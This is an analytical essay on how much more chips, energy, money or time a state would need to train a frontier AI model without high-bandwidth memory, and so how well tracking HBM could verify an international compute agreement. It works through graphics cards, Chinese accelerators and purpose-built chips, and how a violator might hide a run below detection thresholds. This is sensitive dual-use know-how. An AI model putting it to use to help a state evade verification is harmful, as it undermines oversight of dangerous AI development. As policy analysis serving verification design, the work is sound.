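# Estimating the cost and energy penalty of a frontier AI training run on hardware without high-bandwidth memory

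## Why high-bandwidth memory matters to AI agreements, and what the penalty is

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside a processor in the same package and feeds it data many times faster than an ordinary computer's memory can. Almost every large AI model is trained on chips that have it. Three companies make nearly all of the world's supply, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since the end of 2024. Some researchers who draft international agreements to limit the computation used to train AI models have chosen HBM as a place to check compliance, because today's AI chips need it and few firms can make it.

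A state without access to HBM could get around such a check by buying or building chips that use other kinds of memory. It would need more chips, more electricity or more time than a rival with HBM. The size of this extra burden, the penalty, determines how useful the check is.

### Four kinds of memory

A processor can store very little data itself. The rest is stored in memory, which engineers judge by capacity (how much data it holds), bandwidth (how much it delivers per second) and energy per bit (how much energy it uses to deliver each bit, in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule).

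HBM, GDDR and LPDDR are all forms of DRAM, the standard memory technology, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. They differ in packaging and in the number of wires. To make HBM, manufacturers stack several DRAM dies (a die is one piece of silicon circuitry) on a base die and connect them with through-silicon vias, vertical wires that pass through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring too fine for any circuit board. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports more than a thousand wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, a recent generation.

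GDDR is the memory used in graphics cards. Card makers solder its chips to the board around the processor. Each chip has only 32 data wires, but each wire carries data three or four times as fast as a wire in HBM. LPDDR was developed for phones and laptops, uses very little power when idle, and is now also used beside some server processors. SRAM, a different technology, is built into the processor die, so data hardly has to travel, but it takes up so much silicon that a die holds only a few hundred megabytes.

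In *MemExplorer*, a design tool for AI chips, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare single devices of each type. They measured some of the energy figures and scaled those for HBM4 and GDDR7 from older generations.

| One device | Capacity | Bandwidth | Energy to read a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, one die | 256 MB | 4 TB/s | 0.1 pJ |
| HBM3E, stack of 8 | 24 GB | 1 TB/s | 3 pJ |
| HBM4, stack of 12 | 36 GB | 2 TB/s | 2.2 pJ |
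| GDDR7, one chip | 3 GB | 128 GB/s | 5.6 pJ |
| LPDDR5X, one package | 16 GB | 77 GB/s | 5 pJ |

On these figures, matching the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack takes eight GDDR7 chips or thirteen LPDDR5X packages. A designer can add only so many, because each device needs a stretch of the processor's edge for its connections. Chipmaking machines print dies of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and designers usually keep two edges for memory, so at most two 33-millimetre edges, or 66 millimetres, are available. That length fits either six HBM3E stacks, which deliver 6 TB/s, or sixteen LPDDR5X packages, which deliver about 1.2 TB/s.

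The same calculation underestimates GDDR (graphics memory). Wu and colleagues allot 11 millimetres of edge to each memory chip, which would leave room for six. But Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has sixteen GDDR7 chips around one processor and gets about 1.8 TB/s from them. GDDR is therefore a better substitute for HBM than their table implies, though it still falls well short.

On-chip SRAM takes far less energy to access than DRAM, but it holds too little for large language models. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy of a DRAM access at roughly a hundred times that of an on-chip access (the table above gives thirty times for HBM3E and nearly sixty for GDDR7). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) recounts that Cerebras and Groq both built chips around SRAM alone and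 later had to add external DRAM because language models had outgrown the SRAM.

### Why inspectors might watch HBM

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Chinese firms make ordinary DRAM in bulk, but none yet makes HBM in volume (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026).

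A DRAM factory can't easily switch to HBM unnoticed. If it could, the small number of HBM makers would not help an agreement much. The factory needs extra etching, plating and grinding tools to form the vertical wires, and Patel and colleagues name this tooling as the main bottleneck in converting a line. It also needs machines that bond the layers with an accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre or better. Bonding errors compound, so if each of the twelve bonds in a twelve-layer stack succeeds 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks come out good. For years one Korean firm, Hanmi, had a near monopoly on the bonding machines. In April 2025 it pulled its service teams out of SK Hynix's factories in a quarrel over orders to a competitor. Patel and colleagues estimate that this left SK Hynix, the world's largest HBM maker, months, if not weeks, from being unable to ship.

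The stacks then have to be joined to a processor, usually with CoWoS, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* puts TSMC's share of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2024 at about 90%.

The plan in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on this concentration. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through packaging to its installation in a monitored building, and because so few plants are involved, the parties could halt production if necessary. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today to keep new chips from escaping monitoring. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts similarly, by monitoring HBM production, processor fabrication and packaging, and by recognising AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity.

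Export law already treats HBM as an item to be counted. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added HBM to its control list if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* quotes this threshold. The rule covered every stack then in production, and it also applies to stacks made outside the United States, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. A GDDR7 chip delivers less than 1 gigabyte per second per square millimetre.

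One clause of the export rules requires accounting similar to what inspectors would want. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets exporters send older, slower stacks to certain packaging plants if the finished chips come back. The exporter must then check that those chips contain as many stacks as it sent, and must resolve or report any gap of more than 1% as a red flag. The clause covers only stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so it is a small-scale precedent for counting individual stacks.

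These controls have a mixed record. AI Frontiers cites reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the rules took effect. Other reports describe Taiwanese firms that attached HBM loosely to very simple processors, which the rules allowed, so that buyers in China could remove it. An agreement signed by both sides would give inspectors access that export officials lack, but it would still have to deal with stockpiles built up beforehand.

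A treaty could not control ordinary DRAM the way it could control HBM, because nearly everything with a processor uses DRAM. GDDR falls between the two. The same three companies dominate its production, so a treaty could in principle count GDDR chips as well, but millions of them go into gaming cards and consoles, and inspectors would have to track consumer goods around the world.

### What a state could do without it

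*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the large-scale computing that states declare and ensuring that nobody has any undeclared. Tracking HBM helps with the second task, but only for chips that contain HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators. They leave consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors to later research, including whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that if someone could pool gaming cards into an effective training run, it "would pose major problems for a verification regime".

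Scher and Thiergart also write that if splitting a run across twenty data centres added 30% to its cost, a state that wanted to violate an agreement could comfortably pay. By that standard, a penalty of 1.3 would make HBM tracking nearly useless by itself. A penalty of 20 would be a much larger burden, both financially and because it would make the run harder to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more. A state that keeps each hidden site below that size needs more sites as the penalty grows, and more people who know about them.

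### What happens in a training step

The size of the penalty depends on how training uses memory. A model consists of parameters, numbers that determine its output, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training adjusts the parameters by running the model on large batches of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and repeats the same cycle for each batch.

In the forward pass, the processor reads the parameters layer by layer, computes the model's predictions and writes its intermediate results to memory. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse, reads the parameters and intermediate results again, and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the model's error would change if that parameter changed slightly. In the optimizer update, it reads the gradients and running averages from earlier steps, then adjusts every parameter slightly.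 According to Patel and colleagues, all of this traffic passes through HBM on a current chip.

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter, one to multiply and one to add, and the backward pass takes about four. The optimizer update adds almost nothing to the arithmetic because it happens once per batch instead of once per token, but it moves a lot of data.

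Training can get by with slower memory because it processes tokens in batches. Once the processor has fetched a block of parameters, it can use the block on thousands of tokens before it needs the next one. Training is therefore limited more often by arithmetic than by memory bandwidth, as Patel and colleagues note. A finished model answering a question is limited more often by bandwidth, because it produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each.

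*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the usual case for HBM, warning of expensive processors that sit idle 90% of the time while they wait for slow memory. That concern is fair for answering users but much weaker for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a lot of text and learns from the scores it gets. This phase depends on memory bandwidth much as answering users does, so an estimate for pre-training alone will understate the penalty for a developer who needs both phases.

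### One piece of hardware, four penalties

Peak throughput is the most FLOP a chip can perform in a second. It depends on the number format, since shorter numbers are quicker to multiply, so a fair comparison has to keep to one format; BF16, which uses 16 bits, is a common choice. No chip sustains its peak. It waits for data, for other chips and for repairs. Utilisation, which engineers abbreviate as MFU, is the share of the peak that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. The number of chips for a run follows directly:

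chips = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation × seconds available)

The penalty is the ratio of what a training run needs without HBM to what the same run needs with it. There are four such ratios, for chips, energy, money and time, and they can differ widely for the same hardware.

The energy and cost penalties can differ widely, as the RTX 5090, a card with GDDR7 memory, shows. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on these cards for about $6,900. Nvidia rates the card at about 210 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, against 989 trillion for its H200, a data-centre chip with HBM. At equal utilisation, a run would therefore need 4.7 times as many cards as H200s. Each card draws up to 575 watts and each H200 up to 700, so the run would use about 3.9 times as much energy. But *Puro-2B* reports that the card gives about 2.7 times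 as much computation per dollar, so by that measure the run without HBM would cost only about 0.37 times as much.

A state without high-bandwidth memory can train in the same time by using 4.7 times as many cards, or it can use the same number of cards and take 4.7 times as long.

That 0.37 does not carry over to a frontier model, because it reflects rental prices for a cluster that never exceeded 96 cards. A run tens of thousands of times larger needs a costly network and will probably lose some utilisation. But the ratio is below 1 for a systematic reason. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers, and a chip without it avoids that cost. A state that designs its own accelerator without HBM could instead see a chip ratio near 1 and have to spend heavily on design and factory lines before it has a working chip.

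Which ratio matters most depends on what the state is short of. A state with little manufacturing capacity is limited by chips, one that has to hide its training run by energy, and one in a race by time. Money is probably the easiest of the four for a government to find.

Estimating the ratios starts with a training run and an HBM machine to compare against. The next steps are to pick hardware without HBM, check that its memory is fast enough, divide the model among enough chips to hold it, size the network that links them and set the utilisation from measured runs. Energy and cost can then be calculated from those choices. Machines that rely on SRAM need a separate calculation, and every result needs an error range before anyone can judge whether the penalty would stop a determined state.

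## Choosing the training run and the machine to compare against

An estimate of the penalty should fix the amount of training compute before the hardware, because someone who picks the chip first can easily end up sizing the run to suit it. The right amount depends on the state's goal, which could be to train a model that rivals the world's largest or just one that the agreement forbids.

### How large frontier runs are

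Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

A newer but less well documented figure is about twice as high. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the New York Times for "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10^27, to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hardware makes this plausible. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each can do roughly 2.5×10^15 operations a second in BF16. At 40% utilisation, 100,000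 of them would reach 10^27 operations in about 116 days, a normal length for a large run.

Even 10^27 is below the trend. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have passed that level before the end of 2025.

Some developers now reach the frontier with much less compute. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article also reports his colleague Jared Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and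 Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

Grok 4's 5×10^26 is still a sensible target for a state that wants to match the largest runs. It is better documented than the figure for GPT-6 Astra, and anyone who prefers 10^27 can double the chip counts below. After Anthropic's disclosure, though, it looks like more compute than is necessary to train a frontier model.

### How little an agreement might allow

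*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip with the same peak throughput as the H200.

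The draft sets the ban this low partly because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and partly because algorithms keep improving. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now would match one of 9×10^25 FLOP today.

Existing laws set higher thresholds, and they regulate the models above them rather than ban them. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and the California and New York laws use 10^26. Anthropic has argued for 10^25 since June 2026, so it had a reason to publicise how little compute its models take. A 10^26 threshold would also cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

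If everyone else stops at 10^24 FLOP, a state that breaks the agreement with a run of 10^25 would be well ahead, even without matching Grok 4. A run of that size uses two to two and a half times the compute that the draft treaty gives for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. The estimate therefore needs a target of 10^25 FLOP for a limited breach as well as 5×10^26 for a frontier run.

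Both targets cover only the final run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on final runs with their total R&D compute spending. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A state starting from scratch might therefore need four to ten times the compute of its final run. It could save some of that by copying methods already known to work. MiniMax trails the frontier, and its higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai also trails the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's.

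### From compute to a model

To work out memory and network needs later, the estimate also needs a model of a definite size. The forward and backward passes together take about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For 5×10^26 FLOP, parameters times tokens must equal about 8.3×10^25. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind research published in 2022, is that a fixed compute budget produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the formula becomes 120 × parameters² = 5×10^26, which gives about 2 trillion parameters. The reference run uses exactly 2 trillion parameters, so it needs about 42 trillion tokens. For 10^25 FLOP, the same rule gives a model of about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

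The reference model is dense, so every token passes through every parameter. Many current models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For sparse models, the formula counts only the parameters in use, but the chips still have to store all of them. A sparse model therefore needs more memory for the same arithmetic, so the dense reference run probably somewhat understates the penalty for hardware without HBM.

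### The baseline machine

The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The baseline chip is the H200, which has a peak of 989.5 trillion FLOP per second in BF16. Its utilisation is assumed to be 40% for now. The earlier formula uses these figures to calculate the number of chips.

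Each H200 delivers 989.5×10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96×10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is 3.42×10^21 FLOP over 100 days. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 146,000 chips. Repeating the calculation for other amounts of compute shows how far apart the possible targets are.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H200s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: approval needed above this | 3 |
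| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban above this | 290 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; target for a limited breach | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | 29,000 |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4; the reference run | 146,000 |
| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, approximately | 292,000 |

The draft treaty's 16-chip limit seems well suited to enforcing the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take five years to reach that total. The same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for compulsory approval, in 18 days, so the chip limit does little to enforce the approval requirement.

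A cluster of 146,000 chips is large but no longer exceptional. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. The largest now, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the equivalent of about 700,000, so the reference run would occupy roughly a fifth of it.

Utilisation can change the chip count more than any other input. Denain and Wu use the same formula to calculate chip-hours, but assume only 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At 35% the reference run would need 167,000 chips, and at 15% it would need 390,000. They chose the lower range because the H800 has the same peak performance as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. Hardware without HBM could lose utilisation for the same reasons, which would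 make the penalty larger than a comparison of peak performance suggests.

### What a newer baseline does to the penalty

The penalties are larger if the rival uses a newer chip than the H200. If its chip has 2.5 times the H200's peak performance and 1.7 times its power draw, roughly the figures for Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, the rival needs about 58,000 chips instead of 146,000. The state without HBM needs as many as before. At equal utilisation, the chip penalty for the RTX 5090 graphics card rises from 4.7 to about 12. The energy penalty rises less, from 3.9 to about 5.7, because the newer chip also draws more power.

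The money penalty depends on price, and Epoch estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. At that rate, a baseline two years newer would raise the card's cost ratio from 0.37 to about 0.67. Computation would still be cheaper on the card, before counting the network and any lost utilisation.

Blackwell is arguably the fairer comparison for the graphics card, because the RTX 5090 is itself a Blackwell product, as Luo and colleagues note. Comparing it with the older H200 credits it with a generation of progress unrelated to memory. The choice of number format can also understate the gap. Nesov writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with BF16, while earlier chips were about twice as fast. A rival training in 8 bits on Rubin would therefore be further ahead than any BF16 comparison shows.

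The right baseline depends on the question. For a state racing a rival that has the latest chips, it should be those chips. For the penalty of losing HBM to a state that could otherwise have bought H200s, it should be the H200. For a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the ratio to the baseline matters less than the absolute number of chips and megawatts, which don't depend on the baseline.

### Trading time for chips

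A state without HBM can accept a longer run instead of finding more chips. The reference run takes 14.6 million H200-days, so 73,000 H200s could finish it in 200 days. (Going the other way and finishing sooner is harder, since only so many chips can usefully share one batch.)

Algorithms and chips improve while a training run is under way, which limits how long a run should last. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more days of computing, but with older methods and hardware. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, and the run keeps whatever it started with, a run of length L achieves an effective amount of training proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when L = 1/g, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

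Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware improves by the same factor of 1.35. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. Epoch's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of actual runs has been growing by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take two years.

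If the state without HBM trains for 8.6 months while its rival trains for 100 days, it needs about 2.6 times fewer chips than it would to finish in 100 days. The RTX 5090's chip penalty would then fall from 4.7 to about 1.8 against the H200, and from 12 to about 4.6 against Blackwell.

The limit may already be shorter. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and a lower loss means a better model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress, because bigger runs also lower the loss, and 机器之心 reports that scores on a broad index of capabilities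 have not sped up as much. But if algorithms were now improving tenfold a year, the longest sensible run would be 4.6 months.

Under an agreement, the effect could be the opposite. The draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of runs. If the research restrictions worked and only hardware kept improving, the same formula would give 3.3 years. A state could then complete a run of 10^25 FLOP on about 240 H200s without being overtaken by anyone who started later. It would have to keep the project secret throughout, and a government willing to break the compute limit might not respect the research ban either. Still, if the treaty did slow research, a violator could train for longer and so use far fewer chips, with or without HBM.

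## Choosing hardware without HBM and checking that its memory is fast enough

A state without HBM can buy graphics cards or commission a training accelerator that uses ordinary DRAM. The penalties differ enough that each case needs its own estimate.

### The candidates

Luo and colleagues chose the RTX 5090 after comparing it with the H200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with three times the 5090's memory. The table starts with their figures and adds manufacturers' figures for two Chinese cards sold for training, Cambricon's MLU370-X8 (2022) and Moore Threads' S4000 (2023), and for the DF1000, a new chip from Shanghai. Link speeds include traffic in both directions, and a dash marks a missing figure.

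| Chip | Memory type | Dense BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Power | Links to other chips | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (baseline) | HBM3E | 989.5 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | 900 GB/s | TSMC 4N |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | 503.8 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 600 W | 128 GB/s | TSMC 4N |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 209.5 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W | 128 GB/s | TSMC 4N |
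| MLU370-X8 | LPDDR5 | 96 | 48 GB | 0.61 TB/s | 250 W | 200 GB/s | 7 nm |
| S4000 | GDDR6 | 100 | 48 GB | 0.77 TB/s | 450 W | 240 GB/s | – |
| DF1000 | DRAM bonded to the processor | 520 | – | 6.4 TB/s | – | 900 GB/s | 14 nm |

Few other chips with GDDR or LPDDR suit training. Qualcomm's AI200 (768 GB of LPDDR per card) and Intel's Crescent Island (160 GB), both announced in October 2025, are intended for inference, the running of finished models. Tenstorrent offers its Blackhole cards for training as well as inference, but their 32 GB of GDDR6 delivers 512 GB/s, less than a third of the RTX 5090's bandwidth.

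For a while Nvidia planned a much more powerful chip without HBM. It announced the Rubin CPX in 2025 for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes a single processor in a conventional package with 128 GB of GDDR7. Its bandwidth would have been about 2 TB/s, compared with 20.5 TB/s for the standard Rubin chip. Prefill handles all the tokens of a prompt at once, much as training does, and Ma and Patterson note that arithmetic often limits its speed. A chip that was good at prefill could therefore have been fairly good at training too.

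The Rubin CPX was missing from Nvidia's slides in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* reports that Nvidia has since revived the project, citing the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. Kuo expects production to start in the first quarter of 2027, with 168 GB of HBM4 in place of the GDDR7. If he is right, the chip is no longer a candidate.

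### What the peak figures hide

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, 16 times the figure in the table. Both figures are correct, but they differ because of three choices about what to count.

The advertised figure assumes sparsity, meaning that two of every four parameters are zero, so the hardware can skip those multiplications and finish in half the time. Ordinary training doesn't have this pattern of zeros, so the estimate should use the dense figure, which is half as large. Announcements don't always make clear which figure they give. The reference page *Rubin CPX* lists that chip at 30,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, with the note "assume sparse". If that assumption is wrong, the estimated chip count will be off by a factor of two.

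The advertised figure also refers to 4-bit numbers, which the hardware multiplies four times as fast as 16-bit ones.

The remaining factor of two comes from a restriction that Nvidia built in. Multiplying two matrices means adding up thousands of products in a running total, which training normally keeps in 32 bits (FP32) because rounding errors would build up in a shorter format. Luo and colleagues explain that Nvidia halves the speed of the RTX 5090's matrix units when they accumulate in FP32. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same processor design without this limit. Its 4-bit peak is four times its BF16 peak, compared with eight times on the 5090.

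A state that could remove the limit would need 2.4 cards for each H200 instead of 4.7. It could also avoid the limit by keeping totals in 16 bits and accepting the rounding errors, but that would be risky on a run this long. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H200's nominally 32-bit totals have only 22 bits of effective precision, according to Luo and colleagues, so an 8-bit comparison makes the H200 look slightly better than it is.

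### What a purpose-built chip could reach

Graphics cards also devote die area to hardware that training never uses, such as circuits for drawing triangles and tracing rays of light. The H200's die measures 814 square millimetres and the RTX PRO 6000's about 750, and the H200 has 1.8 times the BF16 throughput per square millimetre. The manufacturing process explains none of this difference, because TSMC makes the H200 and both RTX cards on the same process, 4N.

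A designer who matched the H200's compute density on a 750-square-millimetre die would get about 910 trillion FLOP per second. The chip penalty would be about 1.1, compared with 2.0 for the RTX PRO 6000. This is optimistic because it assumes a design team as good as Nvidia's and access to TSMC's process.

A state that can't buy HBM probably can't use TSMC's best processes either. Nvidia's older A100, which has HBM and which TSMC makes at 7 nanometres, reaches 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a run would need 3.2 of them for each H200. A state limited to 7 nanometres would therefore face a penalty of about 3 even with unlimited HBM. With MLU370-X8 cards, also made at 7 nanometres, a run would need 10.3 for each H200. Replacing their LPDDR with HBM wouldn't change their peak speed, so the run would still need about as many. Attributing the whole ratio to missing HBM would overstate how much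 an HBM check achieves.

At 40% utilisation, finishing the reference run in 100 days would take about 691,000 RTX 5090s, 287,000 RTX PRO 6000s or 1.5 million MLU370-X8s. The limited breach of 10^25 FLOP would take 13,800, 5,700 or 30,000 of these chips, respectively. With a purpose-built chip capable of 910 trillion FLOP per second, the reference run would take about 159,000 chips, close to the baseline's 146,000. These counts assume that memory is fast enough to keep the processor busy.

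### The bandwidth test

Engineers check this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* sets out. It compares two numbers. Arithmetic intensity belongs to the task, and is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it moves to or from external memory. The critical intensity belongs to the chip, and is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. The speed a chip can reach on a task is then:

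throughput = the smaller of peak and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Faster memory helps only when the task's intensity is below the chip's critical intensity, because the processor is then waiting for data. Above that level, arithmetic speed is the limit. The H200's critical intensity is 989.5 ÷ 4.8, or about 206 operations per byte. The RTX PRO 6000's is 280, and the RTX 5090's is only 116.

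Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Take m tokens, each represented by k numbers, and multiply them by a matrix of k × n parameters. This takes 2mnk operations. In BF16, each number takes two bytes, so reading both inputs and writing the result moves 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes. The intensity is the ratio of the two:

intensity = 1 ÷ (1/m + 1/n + 1/k)

If all three dimensions are 8,192, the intensity is 8,192 ÷ 3, or about 2,700 operations per byte. This is 13 times the H200's critical intensity and 23 times the RTX 5090's. The backward pass multiplies matrices of the same three sizes in a different order, so its intensity is the same.

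The figure of 2,700 is an upper limit because it assumes that each number crosses the memory interface only once. Each of the three matrices takes 134 MB, and a processor usually can't hold them all, so it computes the result in blocks and reads some of the inputs several times. With blocks of 2,048 by 2,048, the running totals occupy 17 MB on the die and the intensity drops to about 900. That is still at least three times the threshold for every chip in the table.

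A purpose-built chip has a smaller margin. If it had the H200's peak throughput and the sixteen GDDR7 chips of an RTX 5090, its critical intensity would be about 550. With sixteen LPDDR5X packages instead, which deliver about 1.2 TB/s, it would be about 800. Both are below 900, but the LPDDR5X design is close to the limit.

Bandwidth therefore puts a soft limit on how fast a chip without HBM is worth making. At 900 operations per byte, GDDR7 can supply data fast enough for about 1,600 trillion FLOP per second, and LPDDR5X for about 1,100 trillion. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips reach about 2,500 trillion. Larger blocks would raise the limit. Doubling a block's side increases the intensity to about 1,600 operations per byte but quadruples the on-chip memory needed, to 67 MB.

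The Rubin CPX seems to have exceeded this limit. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, quotes industry sources who say that prefill in production needs high bandwidth and capacity, and that GDDR7 fell short. Because prefill resembles training, this could be evidence against training on GDDR too, but it is weaker evidence for chips without the CPX's extreme ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Even if the CPX's advertised peak is sparse and the dense figure is half as large, its critical intensity in 4-bit arithmetic would be about 7,500. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices with 4-bit inputs and a 16-bit result has an intensity of at most about 5,500. Memory bandwidth would therefore have limited the CPX even on large matrices, while the RTX 5090 in BF16 has a wide margin.

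### How many tokens a matrix needs

The formula also shows how large a multiplication must be to reach a chip's critical intensity. If k and n are both 8,192, the intensity depends on m, the number of tokens processed each time the parameters are loaded onto the chip. The next table gives the smallest sufficient m for each chip, assuming again that every number crosses the interface once.

| Chip | Critical intensity (operations per byte) | Tokens needed |
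|---|---|---|
| DF1000 | 81 | 80 |
| RTX 5090 | 116 | 120 |
| S4000 | 130 | 130 |
| MLU370-X8 | 156 | 160 |
| H200 | 206 | 220 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 280 | 300 |
| Purpose-built, H200's peak, GDDR7 | 550 | 640 |
| Purpose-built, H200's peak, LPDDR5X | 800 | 1,000 |

The RTX 5090 needs fewer tokens than the H200, partly because Nvidia's restriction on accumulation slows its arithmetic but not its memory. At the full rate, its critical intensity would be about 233, slightly higher than the H200's.

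Pre-training normally exceeds these numbers easily. Luo and colleagues gave each card two sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time, or 8,192 tokens in total. They timed the main operations at different sizes and chose the smallest size beyond which speed stopped rising noticeably. A larger size would have filled the card's memory with intermediate results. A small memory can therefore cause a bandwidth problem indirectly, by limiting the developer to too few tokens at once.

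### The parts of training that memory does limit

Some steps fall below the critical intensity on every chip. They matter only if they take a noticeable share of the time.

The optimizer update has the lowest intensity. The common Adam method moves some 30 bytes per parameter and does only about a dozen operations on them, which is less than one operation per byte. But the update happens only once per batch, and at most it reads and writes the chip's entire memory once. This takes 36 milliseconds for the 32 GB on the RTX 5090 and about 160 milliseconds on the MLU370-X8, which takes the longest of these cards. The reference run processes 4.9 million tokens a second, so a batch of 50 million tokens would take about ten seconds, and the update would take less than 2% of that time on any of these cards.

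Normalisation, which rescales the numbers between multiplications so that they stay in a manageable range, also does very little arithmetic per byte. So do the additions and simple functions around it. In a standard design, these steps move about 18 vectors of the model's width per token in each layer, or 36 bytes per unit of width. The layer's matrix multiplications take about 24 × width² FLOP. Dividing the first by the bandwidth and the second by the peak gives the time for these steps as a share of multiplication time:

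share ≈ 1.5 × critical intensity ÷ width

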